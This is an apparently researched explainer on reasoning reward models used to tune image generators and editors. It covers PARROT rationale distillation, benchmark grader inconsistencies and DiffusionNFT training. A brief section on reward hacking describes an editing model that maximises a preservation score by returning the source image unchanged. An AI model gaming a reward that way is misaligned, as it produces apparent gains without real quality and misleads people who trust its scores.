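# Reasoning reward models for image generation and editing: reinforcement learning and prompt rewriting at test time

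## How image models are tuned against a judge's scores

A reasoning reward model inspects a computer-made image, writes an assessment of it and then gives it one or more scores. Most start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. Researchers train reward models on human preferences so that the scores come close to what people would give. They then use these models to improve image generators, which make an image from a text prompt, and image editors, which change a given image according to an instruction.

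Reward models for images existed before reasoning reward models. Many output only a number, and researchers call these scalar reward models. Reasoning reward models also write an assessment, or rationale. A score can guide the training of an image model, while a rationale can also supply material for a better prompt. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one reward model for both purposes and reported gains from each. It is harder to tell how much of such a gain comes from the written reasons rather than from better scores or abilities the image model already had. That depends on how tuning works and who does the grading.

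### From noise to image

Most current generators and editors are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both learn to reverse a process that destroys images. Training takes a real picture x₀ and a sample of random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion that depends on a time t between 0 and 1. In the simplest flow model the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The mixture xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε is the clean picture x₀ at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. As t grows, it moves in a straight line from picture to noise, so its velocity, the rate at which xₜ changes with t, is ε − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the time and the prompt, and predicts that velocity. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. *Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the mixture, which replaces 1 − t and t with two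 schedules, αₜ and σₜ.

Generation runs in reverse. The program starts from pure noise, computes a velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats until t reaches 0. With 20 steps, each covers a twentieth of the distance. A single step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with many pictures and the network can predict only their average direction. The prediction becomes more precise as the picture forms. Different starting noise produces a different picture for the same prompt, and tuning methods rely on this to get several attempts to compare.

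An image editor needs the source image as well as the text. *Step1X-Edit* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an open editor of the same name, from the Chinese company StepFun, that uses the source in two ways. A VLM processes the source together with the instruction and produces vectors that represent the requested change. Separately, an encoder compresses the source into tokens, small blocks of numbers, which sit beside the noisy tokens of the new image while the network predicts the velocity. These source tokens carry the detail that the edit should preserve.

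### From human choices to a score

Training a reward model requires human judgments, and choices between two images are easier to collect than marks on a scale. The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

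When two images have equal scores, the probability that people prefer either one is 0.5. A one-point lead raises the leading image's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. The reward model is trained on many pairs to minimize −log P, where P is the probability it gives to the image people chose. The loss is 0.31 when that image leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. When it trails, training adjusts the weights toward reversing the order.

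The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two images' scores. Adding ten points to every image's score changes nothing, so a score doesn't show on its own whether an image is good or bad. The formula also keeps rewarding a wider gap, even when the pair is already in the right order. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found that a reward of this form pushed their judge's scores towards the two ends of its scale.

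A judge here is any model that scores images, whether or not it was trained to. ImageReward, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, is an early scalar reward model for text-to-image generation. Its successors differ in whether they output an explanation and in whether they score one image by itself (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). For example, given the instruction "make the red car blue", a pairwise model might compare image A, where the car is blue but the house behind it has lost a window, with image B, where the car is blue and the house is intact.

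| Kind of judge | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, scalar | A | 1.2 |
| Pairwise, choice only | A and B | B |
| Pointwise, reasoning | A | The car is blue, as requested. A window of the house is missing. Instruction 3.9; preservation 2.4; visual quality 3.5. |
| Pairwise, reasoning | A and B | Both cars are blue. A loses a window of the house and B keeps it. Preservation: A 2.4, B 3.8. Better image: B. |

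The reasoning outputs in the table imitate the format of RationalRewards, which scores each aspect from 1 to 4. Averaging the three scores for image A gives a single reward of about 3.3.

Pairwise judging matches how people supply the data, but it gives no absolute score for a single image. It also scales badly, since judging every pair among 16 attempts at the same prompt takes 120 comparisons. Reinforcement learning and prompt rewriting are both simpler with a judge that can assess one image alone, so several systems learn from pairs but score images one at a time.

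With a scalar reward model, a program can compute how a small change in the pixels would change the score and pass that information back to the generator. A reasoning model writes an explanation one word at a time before it gives a score, and derivatives can't be carried back through each choice of word. As Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), this rules out tuning methods that need a differentiable reward. Reinforcement learning still works because it needs only the final score.

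### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

The direct way to use a judge is to change the image model's weights. Reinforcement learning on diffusion models began in 2023 with DDPO, by Black and colleagues, and DPOK, by Fan and colleagues. Both treated the removal of noise as a series of decisions and reinforced the ones that led to a high reward.

Newer methods compare attempts at the same task. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt from different starting noise, and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm then computes a group-relative advantage for every image:

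Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose image A from the example, with its reward of 3.3, belongs to a group of four. The group's rewards have a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

| Image | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C | 2.5 | −0.8 | −1.63 |
| D | 3.7 | +0.4 | +0.82 |
| E | 3.7 | +0.4 | +0.82 |

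Training makes results like D and E more likely and results like C less likely. Image A has no effect, despite its respectable score, because that score is the average for this prompt. Comparing images within a group stops easy prompts, where every image scores well, from dominating the training. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the sampling steps and favours the better samples, while DiffusionNFT uses a weighted loss to move the predicted velocity towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. Groups are larger in practice, with Guo and colleagues using 24 images and Zhao and colleagues using 16.

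Dividing by the standard deviation makes the quality of the judge matter more. If the four rewards were 3.30, 3.22, 3.34 and 3.34, the differences would be ten times smaller than in the table, but the advantages would be exactly the same. If those small differences are random noise in the judge's scoring, the image model trains on the noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. If all four images receive the same score, the model learns nothing from the group. A useful judge therefore has to score consistently and distinguish between images of different quality.

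In this kind of training, the image model never receives the judge's written rationale. RationalRewards, for instance, averages the scores for the separate aspects into one number per image and discards the text. Writing reasons can therefore help the image model only by making the judge's scores more accurate.

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and change the prompt. In a Generate-Critique-Refine loop, the generator makes an image, the reward model criticizes it and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again. Here the reward model's words do reach the image model, as part of its new input. Researchers call this test-time prompt tuning because it happens while the system is serving a request. It works even with a generator whose weights only its developer can change. However, it adds computation to every request, whereas reinforcement learning takes a great deal of computation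 once and adds none to each later image. Rewriting a prompt can also only bring out abilities that the generator already has but the original wording failed to use.

### Reward hacking

A reward model learns an imperfect approximation of human judgment from a limited number of examples. Tuning pushes the image model towards whatever raises the score, including images that the reward model scores too highly. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. For example, an editing model can get full marks for preservation by returning the source image unchanged.

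The training curve still looks good while this happens, so detecting it takes a measure that wasn't used in training, such as human ratings or a benchmark with a different grader. Most benchmarks for image models now use a VLM as grader. This makes them cheap to run, but they can make some of the same errors as the reward model.

### The benchmarks and their graders

Seven benchmarks recur in this field. Four of them grade images, and three grade the judges.

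| Benchmark | What it tests | Who or what grades |
|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench++ | Whether a generated image meets each requirement of its prompt | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| GEdit-Bench | Real users' edit requests: instruction following and image quality | GPT-4.1 |
| ImgEdit-Bench | Nine kinds of edit, such as adding, removing or replacing an object | GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, depending on the paper |
| PICA-Bench | Physical realism of edits, such as shadows and reflections | The benchmark's own protocol |
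| MMRB2 | Whether a judge picks the image that people preferred (generation and editing) | Human choices |
| GenAI-Bench | The same | Human choices |
| EditReward-Bench | The same, for editing only | Human choices |

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 600 prompts, each with one to ten test points, such as the number of objects, a negation or a legible line of text. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro answers yes or no for each point and explains its answer. The overall score is the average of ten category scores, in percent, so a gain of 20 points in one category raises the total by only two. FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, scores 60.97 overall on the short English prompts, with 85.00 for style and 29.77 for logical reasoning. The benchmark also comes with a downloadable grader trained to reproduce Gemini's answers, so the scores in two papers may come from different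 graders.

GEdit-Bench consists of 606 edit requests that Liu and colleagues selected from more than a thousand they found on Reddit and elsewhere online. Its scoring method, VIEScore, asks a VLM for two marks from 0 to 10 on semantic consistency (whether the edit carries out the instruction) and two on perceptual quality (whether the image looks natural). According to *SketchAssist* (2025), an image's overall score is the geometric mean of its lower consistency mark and its lower quality mark. For example, an image with marks of 9 and 6 for consistency and 8 and 9 for quality scores √(6 × 8), or about 6.9. A beautiful image that ignores the instruction can therefore score zero. A model's overall score is the average of these per-image scores, so it can be well below both its average consistency score and its average quality score.

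An editor's score depends on the grader. GPT-4.1 gave Step1X-Edit an overall score of 6.44, while the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same images 7.07. Qwen was even more lenient with InstructPix2Pix, a weaker editor, which received 4.58 from Qwen and 3.22 from GPT-4.1. The gap between the two editors was therefore smaller under Qwen.

People may disagree with both. Liu and colleagues asked 55 participants to rate the results of four editors on GEdit-Bench. On the images that all four editors returned, participants rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash highest, while GPT-4.1's scores placed it last. The researchers attribute its popularity to how well it preserved the subjects' identity. One modest user study does not discredit the benchmark, but a gain of a few tenths on GEdit-Bench means a higher score from GPT-4.1 and is only indirect evidence that users would prefer the results.

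ImgEdit-Bench averages 1-to-5 scores for instruction following, edit quality and detail preservation. Papers that claim to follow its original protocol report different graders. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) reports using GPT-4o, and *VIBE* (2026) reports using GPT-4.1.

PICA-Bench covers eight aspects of physics, including reflection, refraction, deformation, and cause and effect. In the RationalRewards paper, Wang and colleagues use it as a test on material unlike their training data. They say they followed the benchmark's protocol but do not name the grader.

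The benchmarks for judges are simpler. Each item is a pair of images with a known human preference, and the score is the share of pairs where the judge agrees with that preference. Random guessing would score 50%. On the text-to-image part of MMRB2 (Multimodal RewardBench 2), the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 50.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.4%. A pointwise judge scores the two images separately, which can produce ties, so papers have to decide how to count them. Bai and colleagues exclude ties from their main text-to-image figures.

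The size of these tests limits how precisely they measure accuracy. MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs each for generation and editing, and GenAI-Bench has 1,700 and 900, but the version of EditReward-Bench in the RationalRewards paper has only 133. At an accuracy of about 66%, sampling error alone is roughly eight points in either direction with 133 pairs, compared with three with 1,000. Two projects, EditReward and EditScore, also each released a benchmark called EditReward-Bench. The RationalRewards paper uses EditReward's version, while Guo and colleagues use EditScore's. The judge EditScore-7B gets 65.9% on EditScore's version and 60.0% on EditReward's, so accuracies on the two are not directly comparable.

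### Why scores do not carry over between papers

Four of the papers on reward models report how FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an open image editor from Black Forest Labs, scores on the English part of GEdit-Bench before any tuning. Three of the four then tune it, each with its own judge.

| Paper | Judge | Consistency before | Quality before | Overall before | Overall after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
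| Wang and colleagues | RationalRewards | 7.16 | 7.37 | 6.51 | 7.37 |
| Bai and colleagues | Thinking Reward Model | 7.07 | 7.30 | 6.44 | 6.72 |
| Zhao and colleagues | FIRM | 6.52 | 7.38 | 6.00 | not tuned |
| Guo and colleagues | Edit-R1 | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 | 6.24 |

The starting scores differ by 0.74, more than the whole gain from either Edit-R1 or the Thinking Reward Model, so final scores should not be compared across rows. Tuning with Edit-R1 improved the editor's score, but the resulting 6.24 is still below the untuned 6.51 in the RationalRewards paper. Nearly all of the difference in starting scores is in semantic consistency, while the quality scores agree to within 0.13.

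Differences in ordinary settings can produce gaps of this size. In *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025), the open editor Qwen-Image-Edit scores 7.36 with 50 sampling steps and 6.06 with four. Resolution, the version of the grader and the treatment of failed or refused edits can also change the score. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because these settings should be the same for both scores.

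The gain over an untuned model reliably measures the effect of tuning only if the researchers ran the untuned model themselves, and some baseline scores appear to be copied. The scores for untuned Qwen-Image-Edit in the RationalRewards paper (8.00 for consistency, 7.86 for quality, 7.56 overall) match those in *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) to the second decimal. So do the scores that Zhao and colleagues give for the later version of that editor, which they tuned. Independent runs would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the figures probably share a source. If the tuned model was then tested in a slightly different setup, part of the reported gain comes from the setup. Comparing two versions of the same editor, tuned in the same paper with different judges, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the untuned baseline. On FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], for example,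 Wang and colleagues report 7.37 after tuning with RationalRewards and 6.88 after tuning with the scalar model EditReward, a difference of 0.49.

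## RationalRewards: training a reward model to explain its judgments

RationalRewards writes a critique of every image it scores. To train it, Wang and colleagues started with 80,000 pairs of images, each labeled with the one people preferred. About 30,000 pairs are edits from the EditReward dataset, and 50,000 are text-to-image results from HPDv3 and RapidData. The pairs had no human-written critiques, and paying people to explain that many choices would be very expensive, so the researchers had a large VLM write the explanations, with the human choice included in its prompt. They call this method Preference-Anchored Rationalization, or PARROT.

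The idea comes from work on text. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, then trained it on the rationales that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for a new rationale. They left the hint out of the training example so that the model learned to reason from the question alone. After several rounds, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) applied the same rule of keeping only rationales that end in the right answer to reward models for language models. PARROT applies this rule to images, using a separate, larger model as the teacher and giving it a hint for every pair.

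### The rationale as a hidden variable

Wang and colleagues justify PARROT with a derivation from probability theory. Let x stand for the two images and the user's request, y for the human choice, and z for the rationale. The data contain x and y but not z, which makes the rationale a hidden variable. A reasoning reward model writes z first and then gives its verdict, so the probability that it agrees with people is a sum over every rationale it could write:

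P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Training should raise this probability, but no computer can add up all possible texts. The usual way round the problem is to introduce a second distribution, q(z | x, y), which proposes rationales with the answer in view. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the sum unchanged:

log P(y | x) = log Σ q(z | x, y) · [P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y)]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over rationales drawn from q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

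log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

E is the average over rationales from q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the rationales make the human choice easy to predict. The KL term is small when the reward model would generate the same rationales without being given that choice.

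A toy calculation illustrates the bound. In the earlier pair of edits for "make the red car blue", image A lost a window of the house, image B kept it, and people preferred B. Suppose the reward model can write only two rationales: "A has lost a window", with probability 0.4, and "A has the nicer blue", with probability 0.6. It picks B with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second. Its chance of agreeing with people is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

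If q always proposes the missing window, the first term of the bound is log 0.9 = −0.105 and the KL term is log(1/0.4) = 0.916, so the bound is −1.02. Training the reward model until it mentions the window with probability 0.8 lowers the KL term to 0.223 and raises the bound to −0.33. The chance of picking B rises from 0.54 to 0.78.

These numbers would be the same whether or not the house in image A is really missing the window. The bound requires only that the rationale be valid, which Wang and colleagues define as containing enough information to predict the preference.

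### One pair through the pipeline

Each phase of PARROT corresponds to a part of the bound.

| Phase | What happens | Role in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A 32-billion-parameter teacher writes a rationale with the preferred image named in its prompt | Supplies the distribution q |
| Filtering | The teacher tries to recover the preference from the rationale, and failures drop out | Raises the first term |
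| Distillation | An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the surviving rationales without the hint | Shrinks the KL term |

For the car pair, the teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, receives the source image, both edits, the instruction and a scoring guide. The prompt also contains the line "Hint: human preference is: B". The teacher scores both edits on several aspects and names a winner for each. It then writes a summary. It might write that both cars are blue as requested, but that only A has lost a window.

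The hint is there because even strong VLMs often disagree with people. Gemini 3 Pro picks the image people liked less in about a quarter of the MMRB2 pairs, and the teacher does so in about a third. Without the hint, the teacher would often write rationales for the wrong image.

In the filtering phase, the teacher gets a new prompt with the instruction and the finished rationale, but not the hint. It must choose which image the rationale favors, or answer "Tie". The missing window in the car example points to B, which matches the human choice, so that rationale is kept. About 72% of rationales pass, leaving about 57,600 of the 80,000 pairs.

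The student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then receives the images and the instruction but no hint. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that it generates the surviving text, including the scores and the winners. Because the teacher's distribution q is already fixed, the only way to reduce the bound's KL term is to make the teacher's rationales more likely under the student, which this fine-tuning does.

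The filtering phase matches the theory less closely. The first term of the bound concerns the student's probability of reaching the human verdict, but the filter queries the teacher and reduces the probability to a yes or no. The derivation gives a good reason for the pipeline's general structure but doesn't determine its details.

### From pairs to single images

A judge trained only on pairs often does poorly with a single image because it relies on the contrast between two. Wang and colleagues therefore add a step they call pointwise projection, which is not part of the bound. The teacher receives one edit at a time, along with the source image, and uses the filtered comparison as a reference. It then scores the edit from 1 to 4 on up to four dimensions, with decimals allowed.

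| Dimension | A score of 4 | A score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text faithfulness | Everything in the request is there, with no unrequested changes | Key elements are missing or contradict the request |
| Image faithfulness (edits only) | Everything that should survive from the source does | The edit ignores or destroys key parts of the source |
| Physical and visual quality | Plausible light, shadows, shapes and anatomy, with no visible flaws | Impossible geometry, distorted anatomy or severe flaws |
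| Text rendering (if the request involves text) | Correct, legible and well integrated | Unreadable or missing |

Image A might receive the same scores as in the earlier example, including 2.4 for image faithfulness because of the missing window, while image B might get 3.8 on that dimension. Under the prompt, the teacher must write as if it were judging each image independently, without mentioning the comparison. The student trains on these judgments without seeing the comparison, so it has to learn to detect a missing window from the source and the edit alone. Training mixes these single-image examples with the pairwise ones.

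Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this step can fail in two ways. With calibration drift, the better image still scores higher, but the scores are wrong in absolute terms, as when a clearly poor image gets a high mark. With context dependence, an image's score varies with the image it was earlier compared to. If A had been compared to an edit that left the car red, A would probably have been praised for following the instruction, and the window might never have been mentioned. A could then have scored well above 2.4 for image faithfulness.

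The detailed scoring guide is meant to limit calibration drift. The researchers rely on the instruction to judge independently to limit context dependence, but this is weak protection because the same prompt encourages the teacher to use whatever is helpful in the comparison. They describe no filter for the single-image assessments, not even a check that the preferred image receives the higher average score.

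The reported amounts of data are also not fully consistent. Two assessments per pair would give 43,200 examples for editing, which matches the reported figure, but 72,000 for text-to-image generation, where the reported figure is about 55,000. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What the filter can catch

Wang and colleagues write that the filter discards hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things the images do not show, and they repeat the claim on the model's download page. They list three common faults in the rejected rationales but give no counts. Some rationales describe something that isn't there, such as a sunset, some favour the wrong image despite the hint, and some are too vague to favour either.

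The published filter prompt gives the teacher the instruction and the full rationale, with all its scores and winners, but no images. The teacher can therefore detect a rationale that favours the wrong image or neither image, but not an invented detail such as a sunset. A hallucination leads to rejection only if it tips the verdict towards the wrong image.

Suppose the teacher overlooked the missing window and wrote that one door of A's car was still red. This statement is false but supports the right verdict, so the second prompt yields B, which matches the human choice, and the rationale enters the training set. The student then learns to report a red door on a blue car. In the pointwise step, the same comment becomes the reference for scoring A and may lower its score for text faithfulness. The hint may even encourage such errors, because the teacher must justify the human choice even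 when it cannot identify the reason for it.

The paper's formula for the filter lists the images among the inputs, but the text describes the teacher as predicting the preference from the rationale alone, and the printed prompt is consistent with that description. Including the images might not help much, because the teacher could still infer the preference from the scores.

The filter can also reject an accurate rationale. If two images are nearly equal, such a rationale may lead to the answer "Tie", which never matches a recorded preference. Wang and colleagues observe that the teacher tends to ignore the hint when the images differ only slightly. The pairs that pass the filter are therefore probably easier, on average, than the original ones.

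Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that when a question has only two possible answers, poor reasoning often reaches the right one by chance and passes this kind of filter. They left open how to filter it out. Choosing between two images is such a question. PARROT does improve on their procedure, STaR, in one respect. It removes the hint from the prompt before the model gives the answer that decides whether to keep a rationale, whereas STaR left the hint in.

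*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) tests models that explain why a meme is harmful, checking separately whether a rationale is true and whether it supports its verdict. The first test breaks the rationale's descriptive sentences into single facts and checks each against the image. The second uses a judge without access to the image to decide whether the stated facts, if all true, would justify the verdict. PARROT's filter resembles the second test but includes nothing like the first.

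Rationales can agree with a verdict far more often than they are grounded in the image. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four teacher models the human verdict and had them explain why an image does or does not support a message such as "Do not smoke". In samples of these rationales, 98.1% to 100% were consistent with the verdict, but only 79.9% to 85.6% were grounded in the image. A filter like PARROT's would have passed nearly all of them, including most of the ungrounded ones.

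These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The automatic judge of grounding, GPT-6 Astra, was stricter than people. In 78.6% of its disagreements with a human majority, it had rejected a rationale that the majority accepted. Persuasiveness is also more open to interpretation than a concrete error such as a missing window. Training on imperfect rationales still helped. The students' own rationales were grounded 79.3% of the time on average, up from 61.5% before training.

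Wang and colleagues report no comparable check of RationalRewards, so the share of false statements in its training data or critiques is unknown. Its verdicts could still be accurate, since *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents VLMs that reach correct answers through reasoning steps the image does not support. In reinforcement learning, a false reason does harm only if it changes the score, but in prompt rewriting it can become an instruction to the generator.

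### Accuracy as a judge

Wang and colleagues tested how often RationalRewards prefers the same image as people. These are their main results, in percent.

| Judge | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (student before training) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
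| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (teacher, no hint) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| EditReward-7B (scalar) | – | 67.2 | 57.0 | – | 65.7 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.8 | – | – | 67.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 74.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 70.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 66.2 | 78.9 |

RationalRewards improves on the untrained student in every comparison, by 4.8 to 30 points. It also scores 0.1 to 3.8 points higher than its teacher, which is four times its size. These leads over the teacher are small given the sampling error, although all five favor RationalRewards. A student can overtake its teacher here because the human choices contain information the teacher lacks when it judges without a hint.

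Part of the 30-point gain on the editing half of GenAI-Bench may come from learning to give a clear verdict. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 40.5% there, which is worse than chance, so ties or unreadable answers probably count as errors. The treatment of ties also affects scores on the generation half. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the pairs that people had rated as tied or equally bad, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.3% instead of 55.1%.

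Wang and colleagues describe RationalRewards as the most accurate open reward model and competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on both halves of GenAI-Bench and comes within a point on MMRB2 editing, but it trails by 5.1 points on EditReward-Bench and by 6.3 on MMRB2 generation. Their table omits UnifiedReward-Flex, an open model that appeared two months earlier. Kan and colleagues measured UnifiedReward-Flex at 69.2% on MMRB2 generation, five points above RationalRewards.

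RubricRM, which appeared in August 2026, reached 72.0% on MMRB2 generation and 75.4% on editing. It compares two images against a weighted rubric that it writes for each request. Part of its lead comes from a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scores 66.3% on MMRB2 generation before any training as a judge.

The claim that RationalRewards needs 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models also depends on the comparison. UnifiedReward used more than a million pairs, over 12 times the 80,000 used for RationalRewards. EditReward used 200,000, about seven times the 30,000 editing pairs in RationalRewards. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the saving to knowledge the teacher already had.

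Wang and colleagues do not separately report how often the single-image scores rank a pair correctly, although reinforcement learning depends on those scores.

### What the distillation control isolates

To test whether the student improved simply by imitating a larger model, Wang and colleagues trained the same 8B model on the same amount of data from the same teacher, but without PARROT. This distilled model scored 57.4% on MMRB2 generation and 62.8% on GenAI-Bench editing, while RationalRewards scored 64.2% and 80.1%. They conclude that the gains come from structured rationalization rather than access to a larger teacher.

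The control shows that imitating this teacher is not enough. On MMRB2 generation, plain distillation left the student two points below its untrained score, though a difference that small could be chance. But RationalRewards learned from rationales shaped and filtered by 80,000 human preference choices, while the distilled model learned only from the teacher's own judgments, which are often wrong. The gap between them could come from the written reasons, the human choices, or both. Separating the two would require a third model trained only on the human choices.

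Kan and colleagues ran that comparison for RubricRM. They used the PARROT recipe with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, included the human choice in the prompt, and kept a rationale if its weighted scores favoured the image the human chose. They then trained one model on the full rubrics and scores and another on only the choices from the same pairs. The results are percentages for the 9B model before a further round of reinforcement learning.

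| Test | Untrained | Choices only | Choices with rubrics and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generation | 66.9 | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| GenAI-Bench, generation | 63.4 | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| MMRB2, editing | 64.4 | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| EditReward-Bench (EditScore's version) | 72.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

The written assessments helped in all four tests, but by very different amounts. Training on choices alone produced at least 80% of the improvement on GenAI-Bench and EditScore's benchmark, about half on MMRB2 editing, and none on MMRB2 generation. With a smaller 4B model, training on choices alone scored 2.1 points higher on EditScore's benchmark than training with the assessments.

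Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of explaining a judgment. The rubrics came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much better judge than the untrained student, and the student learned from its knowledge of images as well as from the rubric format. Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect on their persuasion task, where adding rationales to the human verdicts changed accuracy by −0.4 to +3.6 points across four student models.

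## RationalRewards as the reward in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues built RationalRewards to train image models as well as to judge images. They tested it as the reward for three text-to-image generators and two editors, comparing it with a scalar reward and with Qwen3-VL-32B, the VLM that had served as its teacher, without any preference training. Training with RationalRewards gave the best overall score in every case, but its gains in text-to-image generation are smaller than the published totals suggest, and the experiments can't show whether the written explanations produced them.

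### DiffusionNFT step by step

The training method is DiffusionNFT (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning for language models uses the probability that the model assigns to its own output, which a diffusion or flow model can't compute exactly. Flow-GRPO gets around this by adding randomness to each sampling step, so that each step has a known probability, but it then has to store all the intermediate steps and can't use some of the more efficient samplers. DiffusionNFT needs only the finished images and their rewards.

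Each round begins with the sampling model, a copy of the image model that lags slightly behind the version in training. It makes a group of images for each prompt, and the judge gives each image a raw reward R. The program then converts the raw rewards to a scale from 0 to 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((R − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

The clip function limits values to the range −1 to 1, and Z sets the scale. The earlier group of four images had raw rewards of 3.3, 2.5, 3.7 and 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.49. If Z is that standard deviation, image A, whose raw reward equals the group mean, gets 0.5. Image C gets 0, and images D and E each get 0.91.

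Zheng and colleagues suggest setting Z to the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation instead would magnify tiny differences. If Z stays at 0.49, a group with raw rewards of 3.30, 3.22, 3.34 and 3.34 gets values between 0.42 and 0.54, so it has little influence on training. Wang and colleagues use the same formula but do not say how they set Z.

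Next, the program mixes each finished image with fresh noise, as in ordinary training, and computes the true velocity v of that mixture. Both models predict a velocity for it. Call the sampling model's prediction v_old and the trained model's prediction v_new. DiffusionNFT combines them in two ways:

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_new

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_new

When β is 1, the positive velocity v⁺ is simply the new prediction. The negative velocity v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of the old prediction. The loss weights the error of each by the reward:

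loss = r·(v⁺ − v)² + (1 − r)·(v⁻ − v)²

A velocity has one component for every number in the image, but one component is enough to show what the loss does. Suppose β is 1, the old velocity is 2 and the true velocity is 3. Then v⁺ is v_new and v⁻ is 4 − v_new.

| Reward r | Loss | Best new velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (v_new − 3)² | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·(v_new − 3)² + 0.5·(v_new − 1)² | 2 |
| 0 | (v_new − 1)² | 1 |

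A reward of 1 moves the model's prediction to the velocity that leads to this image, and a reward of 0 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. An average image leaves the prediction unchanged at 2.

Bad images therefore contribute to learning too. Suppose the same noisy mixture could have come from a good image with velocity 3 or, equally likely, from a bad one with velocity 1. The old model predicts their average, 2. Training on the good image, with a reward of 1, moves the new prediction up to 3. Training on the bad image, with a reward of 0, moves it away from 1, also to 3. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

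The setting β controls how far each image pushes the model. For one image, the best new velocity is

v_new = v_old + (2r − 1)·(v − v_old) / β

At a reward of 1 and a β of 0.1, the best new velocity in the example would be 12 instead of 3. Training takes many small steps and never gets that far for a single image, but a smaller β still allows larger changes. Zheng and colleagues found values near 1 stable and used 0.1 when they wanted the reward to rise faster. Wang and colleagues list a β of 0.0001, which would put the best velocity at 10,002. The loss would then hardly limit the change, so the learning rate and the number of steps would have to limit it. The listed value may also be a mistake, or belong to another setting with the same letter.

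At the end of the round, the sampling model's weights move part of the way towards the new ones. Copying the new weights completely each time makes training fast at first but can cause it to collapse, while moving too slowly makes training impractically long. Zheng and colleagues therefore start with nearly complete copying and gradually reduce it until each update moves the weights halfway. The two models can share most of their weights. In one implementation, verl-omni's *DiffusionNFT Trainer* (2026), they differ only in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Wang and colleagues also train only such an adapter.

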